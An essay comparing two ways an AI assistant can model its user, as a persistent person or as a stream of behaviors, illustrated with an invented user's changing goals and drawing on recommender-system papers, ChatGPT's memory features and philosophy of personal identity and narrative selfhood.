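# Should an AI Assistant Model Its User as a Persistent Person or a Stream of Behaviors?

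## Two ways an assistant can represent its user

Early chatbots began every conversation with no information about the user. AI assistants now carry such information from one conversation to the next, for months and in some cases years, and use it to decide what to recommend, how to answer and, increasingly, what to buy or book on the user's behalf. A system's *user model* is whatever it stores or infers about a user and uses to decide how to respond. It may be a list of notes, a page of prose, a long string of numbers, or a neural network whose weights have adapted to one person's habits.

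Designers have to decide what an assistant's model of its user should represent. A *person model* treats the user as one lasting individual with goals, commitments and a history. A *behavior stream* is a time-ordered record of what the user did, which the system uses to predict the user's next action or help with it. Both are in commercial use, sometimes inside the same product, and they often lead to the same response. They lead to different responses when what someone does this week conflicts with what they said a few months ago. The designer then has to take a view on what makes someone the same person over time and how far people have settled preferences at all, both of which philosophers and psychologists have long debated.

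The term "user modeling" has narrower and wider senses. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology, reserves it for software that finds patterns in behavior and predicts from them, and classes saved notes, account settings and fine-tuning as separate techniques. The wider sense, which includes saved notes, is more useful for comparing the two approaches because a saved note and an inferred pattern can serve the same purpose when the system composes a reply. But the narrower sense reflects a practical difference, since a user can read and correct a note, while an inferred pattern is often stored as a compressed string of numbers that is hard for anyone to inspect.

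### Maya

Maya, an invented user, tells her assistant in January that she is saving to train as a nurse and asks it to talk her out of impulse purchases. In February and March, while working night shifts, she asks it fourteen times to buy her clothes or takeaway, mostly after midnight. In June she writes that nursing was her mother's idea and asks for help planning a year abroad.

One of those orders, such as noodles at 1:40 a.m. on a Tuesday, is a *momentary signal*: a single click, rating, request or remark, made in one mood or context. A *preference* is a person's ranking of some options over others at a given time, and the order is decent evidence that at 1:40 Maya ranked noodles above keeping the money. A *standing goal* is an aim she holds across many occasions, even when she does not act on it. Someone learning the violin is still learning it in a week without practice, and Maya can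 still be saving for nursing school on a night when she spends money. A *value* is something a person thinks is worth caring about, and many preferences follow from it. Maya has not stated any values. Her plan to be a nurse might have come from wanting to look after people, wanting a secure job or wanting to please her mother, and an adviser who knew her reason would give her advice in June that depended on it.

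An assistant never observes a user's goals or values directly, so it has to infer them from momentary signals. Maya's January message is as much a momentary signal as her noodle orders, since she wrote it once, in whatever mood she was in that day. Unlike the orders, the message is about occasions other than the one on which she wrote it. That gives a designer some reason to treat it differently, but it doesn't show that the message was the more accurate signal.

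### Predicting the next action from a log

The behavior stream is how large recommendation feeds work. Meta's engineers gave it an influential form in Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), *Actions Speak Louder than Words*. Older systems ran on thousands of features that engineers had designed by hand, such as a user's past click rate on a topic. Zhai and colleagues replaced most of these with the raw sequence of events and trained a network called HSTU, a relative of the transformers behind language models, to continue it. In outline:

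1. The platform logs each item it showed the user and what the user did with it: item Φ₀, action a₀, item Φ₁, action a₁, and so on. An action might be a like, a skip or a share. Facts that change slowly, such as the user's language or the creators they follow, go into the same sequence as further events.
2. The network converts every item and every type of action into an embedding, a list of numbers that it adjusts during training so that things with similar effects on behavior end up with similar numbers.
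3. An attention mechanism works out how much each earlier event should count toward the current prediction, given what the events are, their order and the time between them.
4. The system adds a candidate item to the end of the sequence, and the network estimates the probability of each possible response to it, p(aₙ | Φ₀, a₀, Φ₁, a₁, …, Φₙ).
5. In training, an algorithm compares these estimates with what the user went on to do and corrects the weights. In use, the system scores many candidates and shows the ones that rank highest.

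A retrieval stage first narrows the catalog to a manageable set of candidates. It predicts the next item itself and learns only from items the user responded well to.

Standard attention rescales its weights so that they sum to one, which makes it hard to tell whether two earlier events were relevant or two hundred. Zhai and colleagues dropped the rescaling because the number of related past events strongly indicates how intense a preference is. By that measure, Maya's fourteen orders indicate an intense preference, while her January request is a single event, if it is logged at all. Their system predicts clicks very well, and in live tests it raised Meta's main engagement measure by 12.4% over its predecessor. Other services have adopted the architecture. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) applies it to listening histories, with one output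 for the next item and another for the next action.

Such systems can make use of a user's distant past. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's successor to HSTU, which reads histories of about 16,000 events and serves billions of people a day. Going from 3,072 events to 16,384, along with adding four layers, cut the error in predicting what users would watch by 0.78%, and the team regards 0.03% to 0.05% as significant. The model still spends more computation on recent events, because its deeper layers process only a short segment of the history. Of the ways the team considered for choosing that segment, keeping the latest events worked best.

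A behavior stream has no place for an aim that the user isn't acting on. Training rewards the network for representing Maya's wish to be a nurse only so far as the wish changes what she clicks. The measures of success have the same gap. In month-long tests, the successor raised viewing by about 4% and various kinds of engagement by 2% to 8%, and Ding and colleagues list these gains in a table under the heading "User value". Zhai and colleagues raise the issue at the end of their paper, suggesting that sequence models could trace long-term outcomes back to short-term decisions and so reduce clickbait. That seems possible in principle, but their experiments measured engagement and consumption.

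### From saved notes to a profile

A person model has to store what Maya said in January, and ChatGPT's memory is the best-documented example of a company building such a store. OpenAI began testing the feature in February 2024 and launched it that April. During a conversation, ChatGPT wrote and kept short notes called "saved memories", usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The examples in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) are facts and tastes more than goals. They include that one user owns a coffee shop, that another's toddler loves jellyfish, and that a kindergarten teacher prefers 50-minute lessons.

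The notes were not updated as time passed, so a user who had come home from Singapore could still get dinner suggestions for Singapore. Notes could also contradict each other. Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* includes OpenAI's example of a user with one note about training for a marathon and another about a sprained ankle.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a second mechanism, a background process it calls dreaming, which writes a synthesis of past conversations whether or not the user has asked it to remember anything. For a year this ran alongside the saved notes because it was not good enough to replace them. The version released in June 2026 works without them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the list of facts has been replaced by a prose profile with headings such as work, hobbies and travel, which the system keeps rewriting.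 OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says that memory can also draw on files and on connected apps such as Gmail. Users can correct the profile, but this summary omits some of what the system may use. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes a topic come up less often but does not delete its source.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of the June version, gives three tests of good memory. The system should carry useful context forward, so that people don't have to repeat themselves. It should follow preferences and constraints, so that a vegetarian gets vegetarian recipes. And it should stay current, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes a statement that the user went. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% for the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to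 71.3%, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

This is real progress, but it would mostly miss Maya's case. The Singapore example tests whether the system can keep track of dates. The traveler has not changed, and everyone would agree on the right update. When Maya writes in June that nursing was her mother's idea, she is revising her account of what she wanted in January, and no date can settle whether she is right. The vegetarian example assumes a preference that stays the same. In February, Maya's saved instruction conflicts with her current request, and "follow preferences" does not determine which one the assistant should follow.

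Researchers do intend memory to cover a user's goals. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 218 papers partly by whom the memory serves. Its "user-centric" class covers memory of a person's goals, preferences and constraints, as opposed to what the agent has learned about doing its own job. Commercial products tend to blend the two models. Sampson and Bogen describe Google's experiment with using search histories, a stream of behaviors, to personalize its Gemini assistant. With Amazon's "Interests" tool, shoppers instead describe in their own words what they care about, and the system keeps searching for products that match.

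### A model that emulates its user

The person model can go well beyond a profile. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern Branwen (2026), an independent writer on AI, proposes giving each user, or "principal", their own language model that emulates their personality, values and preferences and acts for them. Branwen dismisses current memory features as "laughably simplistic" snippets, such as "lives in San Francisco", that a standard chatbot persona consults before answering in its usual voice.

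A guardian angel would store its model of the user in its weights. It trains first on the user's emails, chat logs and past sessions, then on new text as it arrives. When it is unsure what the user would want, it asks, then trains on the answer so it doesn't have to ask again. Branwen expects the questions to be frequent at first and to fall to a few hard ones a day. The expected cost is more than $1,000 a month per user at mid-2026 prices. Branwen's prototype project for summer 2026 was to train a mid-sized model on about a gigabyte of Branwen's own writing.

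Branwen's proposal defines personal identity "pragmatically" as personality, values and preferences. It leaves out autobiographical memory, the body and even the brain: "you are what your brain does." On this definition, a program that captured your personality, values and preferences would deserve the trust you place in yourself.

Branwen recommends an append-only log of everything the user types, reads and answers, in chronological order, and the core training task is to predict the next piece of text. That is close to Meta's approach, so a person model differs from a behavior stream in what its predictions are for, not in its data or its use of prediction. A feed predicts Maya's response to an item to choose what to show her, while a guardian angel predicts what she would say so that it can act in her place. The guardian angel can also ask her questions, and one measure of its success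 is how often she endorses the result.

It is doubtful that emulation gives people what they want from an assistant. A model trained on Maya's behavior through March would be very good at reproducing her habit of ordering noodles at 1:40 a.m. But Branwen also wants a guardian angel to help its user develop their ideals, which requires telling ideals from habits, and a model can predict accurately without doing that. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Guardian Angels* objected that a twin with the same values as its user may still not be on the user's side. This seems right, since two sisters who both want their mother's house are rivals because they share a preference. Branwen treats the twin as the user's ally by definition, but this would need to be a separate design goal, because a twin can want the same things as Maya without wanting her to have them.

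### Maya's year under each model

In January, a pure behavior stream can record almost nothing from Maya's message, because she has neither bought nor skipped anything. If the log includes chat text, the message becomes one event, and it affects later predictions only to the extent that people who write such messages go on to buy less. A person model would record that she is saving to train as a nurse and, separately, that she wants the assistant to argue with her about impulse purchases. That second record is an instruction about how to treat her future requests, which a purchase log has no entry for.

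By the fifth or sixth late order, an assistant that models Maya as a stream of behaviors predicts the next one well. By March it may offer the noodles before she asks, and each order she accepts confirms its prediction. An assistant with a person model would bring up the January request at the first order and, if she told it to go ahead, place the order. After fourteen such nights, it is much less clear what that assistant should conclude, because the orders fit several explanations. Maya may still have the goal but find it hard to stick to at that hour. Takeaway after a night shift may just be dinner, in which case only the clothes were impulse purchases. Or she may have dropped the plan in February and told nobody.

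The stream model handles June more easily. It never represented Maya's nursing plans, so it has nothing to retract, and it predicts travel after a few searches for flights. A person model can fail here by treating her message as one more lapse and reminding her about the nursing fund, an error of the kind stored profiles have made before. Even if it updates, one entry remains uncertain. Maya may have wanted protection from impulse purchases only for nursing school, or she may want it just as much while saving for a year abroad, so the assistant would do better to ask her than to guess.

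It helps to separate three questions: what is true of Maya, what the assistant should store, and what it should act on. A recommender handles all three together. It stores her log, uses its forecast in place of any claim about her, and recommends the top-ranked item. A person model allows the questions to be handled separately, though a profile that contains only "aspiring nurse" already records a remark as a fact.

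Whether Maya still wanted to be a nurse in March is a question about her, and the answer, if there is one, doesn't depend on what the assistant has stored. The assistant can be more cautious in what it records. It can store "In January Maya said she was saving to train as a nurse," which stays true even if she changes her mind, instead of "Maya wants to be a nurse," which can become false without anyone noticing. It may also have reason to store less than it could infer, for instance about how she gets on with her mother.

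A belief about what Maya wants is not enough to decide what the assistant should do. Even if the assistant were certain in March that she still held the goal, the money and the request would be hers, and in January she had only asked it to talk her out of purchases, which did not give it permission to refuse them. It can also act sensibly while quite unsure what she wants, by mentioning the savings plan once and then placing the order.

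## What makes a user the same person over time

An assistant tells its users apart by their logins. If Maya writes in January and again in June from the same account, the software treats both messages as coming from one user. Philosophers ask what makes her the same person in both months, and some of their answers seem to affect how much weight the assistant should give in June to a goal she stated in January.

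The relevant relation is *numerical identity*, which means being one and the same individual at two times, however much that individual has changed. It differs from exact similarity. Two new phones may be alike in every detail and still be two phones, while a phone whose screen has cracked is still the one you bought. In their Stanford lecture notes *Can you be selfish without a self?*, Moore and Gottlieb give the example of a teacher who converts to Catholicism between one class and the next but is still the same person.

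### Memory, psychology and the body

In the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694), John Locke argued that someone is the same person as an earlier one if they are conscious of that person's thoughts and actions. He thought that if a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body with all its memories of being a prince, the cobbler would then be the same person as the prince. On this account, Maya is the person who wrote the January message because she can remember writing it. In 1785 Thomas Reid raised a problem about forgetting. He imagined a general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy, although he still remembered the flogging when he captured the flag. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the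 boy. This is a contradiction because identity is transitive, meaning that if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes how a follower of Locke can repair the account. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or character trait. It comes in degrees, and Parfit counts it as strong when a person has at least half as many direct links from one day to the next as nearly every actual person has. *Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. The general has few direct links to the boy, but he is continuous with him because each day of his life is strongly connected to the day before. On the resulting psychological criterion, someone today is the same person as someone in the past if the two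 are continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is also continuous with that past person. This criterion no longer gives memory a special place, and Parfit would rather have amnesia than an operation that left him with a different and obnoxious character.

Bernard Williams challenged all such views in "The Self and the Future" (1970). Suppose a captor tells you that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that he will first erase your memories, then that he will give you false ones, then that the false ones will match another person's life. Most people find that none of these additions makes them less afraid. If the fear is reasonable, you survive as long as your body does, whatever happens to your psychology. Parfit answered with a longer series of operations that gradually replaces the body as well. By the end the patient is plainly someone else, but no single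 step seems to be the point where you stop existing. Parfit thinks that in the middle of the series, "Will it be me?" is an empty question. It is like asking whether a club that people refound after some years, with the same name and rules, is the old club or a new one just like it. If you already know who met, when and under what rules, there is nothing more to find out.

Animalism, the most developed bodily view today, holds that each of us is a human animal. Olson (2003) gives a short argument for it in *An Argument for Animalism*. A human animal is sitting in your chair. It is thinking, since it has a working brain. You are the only thing thinking in your chair. So you are that animal. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say that there are no such animals, that they can't think, or that two thinkers are sharing the chair. Most animalists add that an animal lasts as long as its biological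 life does, whatever it forgets.

On all these accounts, Maya is still the same person, since she remembers January, has changed gradually and has the same living body. The accounts could differ on a user with advanced dementia whose assistant still has twenty years of their goals on file. The patient may no longer be the person who set those goals by Locke's test, but is the same person on Olson's view.

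### Parfit's division case

The best-known case in *Reasons and Persons* concerns a man who is an identical triplet. An accident ruins his body and his two brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's body. Both people who wake up believe they are him, seem to remember his life, and have his character.

If only one transplant had worked, a believer in the psychological criterion would say that the man had survived, since people do live on after losing large parts of one hemisphere. When both work, he can't be both of the people who wake up, because they are two people, who may live in different cities and never meet. He can't be just one of them either, because nothing favors one over the other. That leaves the answer that he is neither and has ceased to exist. But his relation to each is just what it would have been if the other operation had failed, and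 it is hard to believe that a second success turns survival into something as bad as death. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is *Relation R*, not identity. Relation R is psychological connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause, which for Parfit can be any cause. One person can stand in Relation R to two later people.

Connectedness, one of the two components of Relation R, fades over a long life. Parfit, for example, reports having few memories of what happened to him twenty years earlier. The other component, continuity, can last because a chain of strong daily links can remain unbroken for forty years. Parfit considered connectedness more important, both in theory and in practice.

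In later notes in *Never forget where you came from*, Moore and Gottlieb raise a reasonable doubt about the method. Nobody divides in two, and a theory of rational concern may need only a conception of identity that works for the events of real lives. This weakens the case against identity, but it doesn't affect the point about fading, because fading does happen in real lives. Animalism doesn't avoid Parfit's conclusion either. Olson, an animalist, accepts that identity isn't what matters in survival. *Animals, Persons and Bioethics* criticizes this combination of views because it conflicts with people's conception of themselves and with their practical concerns.

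### From fading connections to fading goals

A designer who wanted an assistant to discount old goals could build an argument on Parfit's:

1. What matters between a person's earlier and later selves is Relation R, not identity.
2. The more important part of Relation R is connectedness.
3. Connectedness fades with time.
4. A goal has authority over what an assistant does for someone now in proportion to that person's connectedness with the self who set it.
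5. So the older a goal is, the less weight the assistant should give it.

Suppose a person loses a tenth of their remaining psychological connections each year. A goal that is *n* years old then has a weight of 0.9ⁿ, or 0.90 after one year, 0.59 after five, 0.35 after ten and 0.12 after twenty. Continuity is intact over the same period, because the person keeps nine tenths of their connections from each year to the next. The rate is only an illustration, since nobody has counted anyone's psychological connections, and there is no reason to expect memories and character traits to fade at the same speed.

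At this rate, Maya's January goal would still have a weight of about 0.96 in June. For the weight to halve by then, she would have to be losing about 81% of her connections a year, which would suggest a brain injury rather than an ordinary change of mind. So the argument can't justify a recommendation feed's strong preference for recent events, and it hardly helps with Maya's change of plans. It would matter for an assistant that had served someone for decades.

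The premise about authority is the weak one. How connected two selves are is a psychological fact, but how much an assistant should defer to one of them is an ethical question, so the premise needs a further argument to link them. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, held that weak connectedness can make a past commitment less binding, because the later self is in some ways like a different person. But some kinds of authority clearly don't depend on connectedness. For example, an executor carries out a will after its author has died and no psychological connection remains.

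The premise also leaves out that a goal is itself one of the connections. If Maya at 35 still intends what she intended at 25, that link is intact however much else she has forgotten, and cutting its weight to 0.35 would discount it because unrelated connections have faded. If she has given up the goal, 0.35 may be far too high. The number makes more sense as a probability. Knowing nothing else, an assistant might guess that there is about a one in three chance she still holds a goal from ten years ago. It could then ask her, and her answer would replace the guess, whereas a discount on the goal's authority would remain whatever she said.

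Parfit's practical conclusions also make the designer's choice harder. He argues that if my later selves are only weakly connected to me, harming them is more like harming other people, so great imprudence is morally wrong and others may have grounds to prevent it. On that reasoning, the money Maya is spending at 1:40 a.m. belongs partly to someone else. Fading connectedness could therefore support an assistant that guards her savings as easily as one that lets her old plans lapse. The choice depends on which selves count and how much, which Richard Pettigrew has tried to settle by giving them explicit weights.

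### Hedden's time-slices

A more radical view drops the discount and gives past attitudes no authority of their own. Hedden defends it in *Time-Slice Rationality*, where a *time-slice* is a person considered at a single moment. Hedden argues that the attitudes you ought to have at one time don't directly depend on your attitudes at other times, and that your beliefs about your own past or future attitudes should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

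Hedden's example is Fickle Frank, a physicist who adopts four interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but physicists at a conference who disagree about the same interpretations do not. Hedden attributes the difference to evidence rather than to the fact that Frank is one person. The physicists have read different things, so they can rationally disagree. If they all had the same evidence, as Frank's time-slices do, they ought to agree too.

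One of Hedden's arguments uses a variant of the division case. A machine in New York scans and vaporizes a woman, then builds exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. We can work out what the woman in Los Angeles should believe from her evidence alone, without settling whether the original woman is either duplicate, both or neither. Hedden concludes that the rules of rationality shouldn't mention identity. His other argument is that being rational means responding sensibly to your own perspective, which consists of your present state of mind.

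*Time-Slice Rationality* is about belief, but the book *Reasons without Persons*, which Hedden (2017) summarizes, applies the view to rationality in general, including the rationality of desires. This broader view is the strongest philosophical support available for modeling a user as a stream. It implies that whether Maya's desire in June for a year abroad is rational doesn't depend on her having wanted to be a nurse in January, however psychologically connected she is to her earlier self. Her old message has the same standing as a letter from someone who knew her well. Hedden considers tying present beliefs to past ones in proportion to Relation R, but objects that nobody has explained why standing in that relation to someone should make their opinions binding on you.

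One worry is that people with no such ties will defeat their own purposes. In Hedden's (2012) variation on a case of Parfit's, a Russian nobleman makes a political donation and later makes another to undo the first. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden compares the earlier and later selves to the suspects in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Few people infer that the pair is irrational. Hedden argues that the rational "ought" applies only to decisions a person can make now. A hiker who could in fact ford a swollen creek, but seriously doubts it, is not irrational to look for another crossing. For something to be one of her options, she must be able to do it and also believe that it is fully under her control. The decisions she will make in twenty years are not under her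 control today, so she can't be rational or irrational to choose a series of decisions spread over decades.

The support for a stream is weaker than it first looks, partly because the view doesn't favor a person's latest attitude simply for being the latest. Hedden points out that knowing you'll believe you're fit to drive after tonight's drinks is no reason to believe now that you will be. By the same reasoning, Maya at the end of a night shift might do well to defer to the judgment she made in January, as she would to a clear-headed friend's.

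The account of wants also rests on a very strong assumption, set out in *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman's (2017) review of the book. It assumes that, given a body of evidence, exactly one set of ultimate preferences is rational, where ultimate preferences are rankings of completely specified possible worlds. Perfectly rational people would then keep the same preferences without trying, because they would have no reason to abandon the right ones. A designer who tells users that the system simply follows what they want can hardly adopt this assumption. Without it, the theory provides little basis for objecting to preferences that change every hour. Lenman describes the book's strategy as "idealise like crazy and outsource almost everything," and objects that no human being has preferences over whole worlds.

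Hedden compares stable intentions to a good memory, which is well worth having but not required by rationality. This matters for assistants because a good memory is much of what people want from one. Someone could fully accept time-slice rationality and still want an assistant to model them as a persistent person, for the same reason they keep a diary.

A review of *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews tests the book's theory on Capricious Carrie, a student who wants to be a doctor one day, a journalist the next and then a biologist, and who at this rate will never graduate. Each day's choice of subject fits her wish for a degree, so by the theory she is not irrational on any day. The reviewer is inclined to accept this and say that Carrie lacks decisiveness, which is a character trait. That may be right, but an assistant that helped her enroll in a new subject each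 morning would give her what she wanted that day while keeping her from the degree she wanted every day.

### Acting as one person

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, a reply to Parfit, Christine Korsgaard supposes that no deep fact makes you the same subject of experience as the person who will have your body next year. She then asks what makes you one person even now, given that you are a bundle of desires, habits and sensations, many of which conflict. Her answer is practical. You have one body to act with, so the conflicts have to end in one action. If the two halves of your brain sent contradictory orders to your limbs, neither would get anything done. And when you deliberate, you choose among your desires for reasons, as if you were something over and above them all, instead of waiting to see which one wins.

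Korsgaard then extends this over time. Careers and friendships take years, and even a trivial action takes some time, so anyone who acts has to count on a later self to continue what they started. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual assumption that people lead one life because they are one person. She thinks that once we consider people as agents, we can't make sense of a self that exists only in the present and has its own interests, which its successors might or might not share.

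Parfit compared a person to a nation, which is just its citizens living together on its territory. Korsgaard prefers to compare a person to a state, which exists because its citizens have adopted a way of making decisions together. A state's statute stays fully in force, however old it is, until the legislature repeals it, which it may do at any time. If Maya's goals work like this, an assistant should care less about how old a goal is than about whether she has revoked it.

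Not every change of mind is a revocation in this sense. Korsgaard considers beliefs and desires more truly a person's own when the person has arrived at or endorsed them, a connection she calls "authorial", than when they have merely persisted unexamined. A person can change drastically and remain the same agent if she is the author of the change. Maya's June message looks like an example. She examined an old aim, decided it had come from her mother, and chose another. Fourteen late-night orders may not reflect any decision of that kind.

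Korsgaard, following Kant, holds that we can regard a person either as a natural phenomenon, whose behavior we explain and predict, or as an agent, who has to choose and justify her choices, and that neither view can replace the other. Modeling Maya as a stream of behaviors means regarding her only in the first way. That may be enough for a feed, but someone who asks for help planning a year abroad is asking as an agent with a decision to make.

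Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that Kantian replies like Korsgaard's fail to break the link between Parfit's account of persons and his practical conclusions. Korsgaard herself leaves open whether metaphysics should guide how people construct their identities, so someone could deliberate as a single agent, learn how weak the connections with a distant self are, and decide to give that self's plans less weight. Her argument also proves less than it seems to about how long someone remains the same agent. To order noodles, Maya has to count on being there when they arrive, but she doesn't have to share a career plan with the person she was ten years ago.

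Michael Bratman's work on planning, beginning with *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), explains in more detail how people hold themselves to earlier decisions. A plan in Bratman's sense is partial. Maya decides to train as a nurse before she knows where, and she then has to work out further questions, such as how to pay for it. She can rule out options that don't fit the plan without weighing each one from the beginning. She also tends not to reconsider the plan, though she still can. A *policy* is an intention about a recurring situation. Maya adopted one in January when she asked the assistant to argue with her about impulse purchases.

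A case in Hedden's dissertation shows how a plan can leave you better off. In it, you have no preference between a scuba trip and a safari, and adding $50 to either one wouldn't give you a preference. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. In the usual sense of the term, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* follows, this means that neither is better and they aren't equally good. You first choose which trip to attach the $50 to, and later choose a trip. You attach it to the scuba trip, then take the safari. Both choices were permissible, but if you had settled on the safari at the outset and stuck to it, you would have had the safari and the $50. Choices between careers, or between nursing school and a year abroad, are plausibly of this kind, and someone who makes them afresh each week can lose much more than $50.

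Bratman also has an answer to the fading of connectedness. Carrying out an earlier intention is one of the links that make up connectedness as Locke's successors describe it, so people who keep to their plans are partly creating those links themselves. If that is right, an assistant that discounted a user's old goals would help cause the disconnection that was supposed to justify the discount.

The standard objection is that deciding to do something can't make it worth doing. If nursing was a poor choice for Maya in January, having chosen it gives her no reason to persist. Bratman agrees that intentions can't create reasons out of nothing. His case for stability is largely that people have limited time and attention, and do better overall if they don't keep reopening settled questions. Hedden can accept all of that and count stability, like a good memory, as merely useful. Podgorski (2016)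 resists this by arguing that norms of rationality apply to processes over time, such as reconsidering a plan, and so can't reduce to norms for single moments. On this approach, how Maya came to drop nursing would matter, not just whether her wants in June make sense by themselves.

Whether persistence is a demand of reason or merely useful may not matter much for an assistant. Either way, it can use Bratman's account and check whether the user has reconsidered a plan. Maya plainly had in June, but when she was ordering dinner at 1:40 a.m., she had said nothing about her plans.

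### One person with conflicting preferences

Even if Korsgaard and Bratman are right that Maya is one agent from January to June, she may not have one set of preferences. At 1:40 a.m. she wants the noodles, and at breakfast she may wish she had kept the money. The two wishes are only a few hours apart, so by Parfit's measure of connectedness, the selves who have them are about as close as two selves can be. Under animalism, both wishes belong to the same person because one animal had both. We therefore can't use any account of what makes her the same person to decide which wish the assistant should have served.

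Having the same preferences doesn't make someone the same person either. The two brothers who wake up after Parfit's operation want all the same things, but they are two people. An assistant can therefore be certain whose wishes it has recorded and still need some other basis for choosing among them. Marya Schechtman, for example, asks which actions, traits and aims are truly a person's own, instead of whether this is the same person.

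## Goals as parts of a life story

An amnesiac who asks "Who am I?" wants to know which person they are, while a confused teenager who asks it already knows that and wants to know what to care about and how to live. In *The Constitution of Selves*, first published in 1996, Schechtman (2018) objects that philosophers have concentrated on the amnesiac's question and neglected the teenager's. Schechtman's answer is that people make themselves who they are by understanding their lives as something like stories. A person's *narrative identity* is the account linking their past, present and intended future through which they understand who they are. If goals belong to such an account, an assistant that records "wants to be a nurse" as an isolated fact has lost much of what it needs to know about the goal.

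### Actions and their histories

Much of this work goes back to Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981). MacIntyre imagines waiting for a bus when a young man he has never met tells him the Latin name of the common wild duck. The sentence makes sense, but it isn't clear what the man is doing by saying it. He may take MacIntyre for someone who asked him about ducks yesterday. His therapist may have told him to practice talking to strangers, or he may be a spy giving a password. Each explanation supplies a short history, and until we have one we can't understand the remark as an action. *The Virtues of Alasdair MacIntyre*, an admirer's essay in First Things, puts this point about intelligibility at the center of his work.

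MacIntyre also gives the example of a man digging in his garden, who may be doing it for exercise, to please his wife, or both. To find out which matters more, we can ask what would make him stop. If he would stop on learning that his wife doesn't care about the garden, he is digging mainly to please her. MacIntyre then extends the idea to whole lives, which he thinks are unified as a quest for the good.

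Charles Taylor, in *Sources of the Self* (1989), also holds that we have to see our lives as unfolding stories, because we can't avoid asking where we stand in relation to what we think is good. Taylor exempts trivial matters such as where to go in the next five minutes, so most orders for noodles can be understood without reference to a life story.

Paul Ricoeur's *Oneself as Another* (1990) distinguishes two ways of remaining oneself. One is sameness, as when someone's habits and character persist. The other is selfhood, and Ricoeur's main example is keeping a promise, which a person can do even after their tastes and feelings have changed. A life story connects the two. An assistant that models its user as a stream of behaviors can easily pick up habits, but it has trouble recognizing promises, especially ones the user is in the middle of breaking.

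### Schechtman's two constraints

Schechtman's version is the most detailed and the easiest to apply to a user model. She thinks the life story is mostly implicit. In the niin & näin interview *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, she explains that people keep track of their lives without narrating them to anyone, and that this background shapes how they act and what they experience. For example, she answers the interviewer's questions as a philosopher at a certain stage of her career.

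Schechtman doesn't define "narrative" precisely, but she names the features that matter to her. In a narrative life, events get their full meaning from their place in the whole. They also differ in importance, and sometimes the importance appears only later, as when someone stops for coffee on the way to work and meets their future partner. A person living such a life takes up several points of view at once, including those of their past and future selves. Schechtman contrasts this with the chains of psychological connections in Parfit's theory, where every connection counts in basically the same way.

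A person can't tell just any story and thereby become its hero. Mackenzie and Poltera (2010), in *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy*, set out the two constraints that Schechtman imposes:

1. The *articulation constraint* requires that people be able to explain, at least piece by piece, why they do what they do and feel what they feel. Schechtman imagines a man whose behavior shows hostility toward his brother, although he has never noticed it. The hostility is part of his story, but it is less fully his than the parts he can explain.
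2. The *reality constraint* requires that the story fit the basic facts and give way to evidence. Elyn Saks, a law professor who has schizophrenia, sometimes believed that she had killed thousands of people with her thoughts. That belief can't help make her who she is. People can still disagree about what the facts of their lives mean.

Mackenzie and Poltera agree that both limits are needed but think Schechtman makes them too strict. The man's hostility may be central to who he is even if he doesn't know about it, but he lacks autonomy because he can't examine or govern a feeling he hasn't noticed. Saks's delusions are false, but it is true that she has them, and she could manage her illness only after she had made that fact part of her story. In *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, Plantikow (2020) objects more broadly that Schechtman treats reality as self-evident and so excludes many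 people with psychiatric disabilities from full personhood.

Schechtman has since revised the theory, which answers part of this complaint. In *Staying Alive* (2014), she separates the moral self, who needs narrative abilities, from the basic person, who doesn't. On this "person-life view", a person is a biological, psychological and social being, and infants and people with dementia are persons without qualification. Other people's stories about someone now count too. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, also titled *Staying Alive*, they are sometimes the only relevant ones, as with infants and people with Alzheimer's disease. An assistant with a record of a patient's goals over twenty years could therefore help a family continue that patient's story. But Schechtman insists that telling a story about another person doesn't make it true, and this applies equally to an assistant's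 summary.

### How psychologists code life stories

The psychologist Dan McAdams turned narrative identity into something researchers can measure. He describes personality at three levels. The first is broad traits such as extraversion. The second is goals, values and plans, which belong to a particular role or time of life. The third is the life story, which explains how someone came to have those goals and where they lead. Two people with similar traits may both want to be nurses, one because she watched nurses look after her dying father and the other because she had good grades in biology.

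In McAdams's life-story interview, the interviewer asks people to divide their lives into chapters. They then describe scenes such as a high point, a low point and a turning point, and say what they expect in the next chapter. Trained coders score each scene against a manual, without knowing how the speaker did on the study's other measures. They look for *redemption sequences*, in which something bad leads to something good, and *contamination sequences*, in which something good leads to something bad. They also rate how far speakers portray themselves as people who make things happen. Two coders score the same scenes independently so that researchers can check how well their scores agree.

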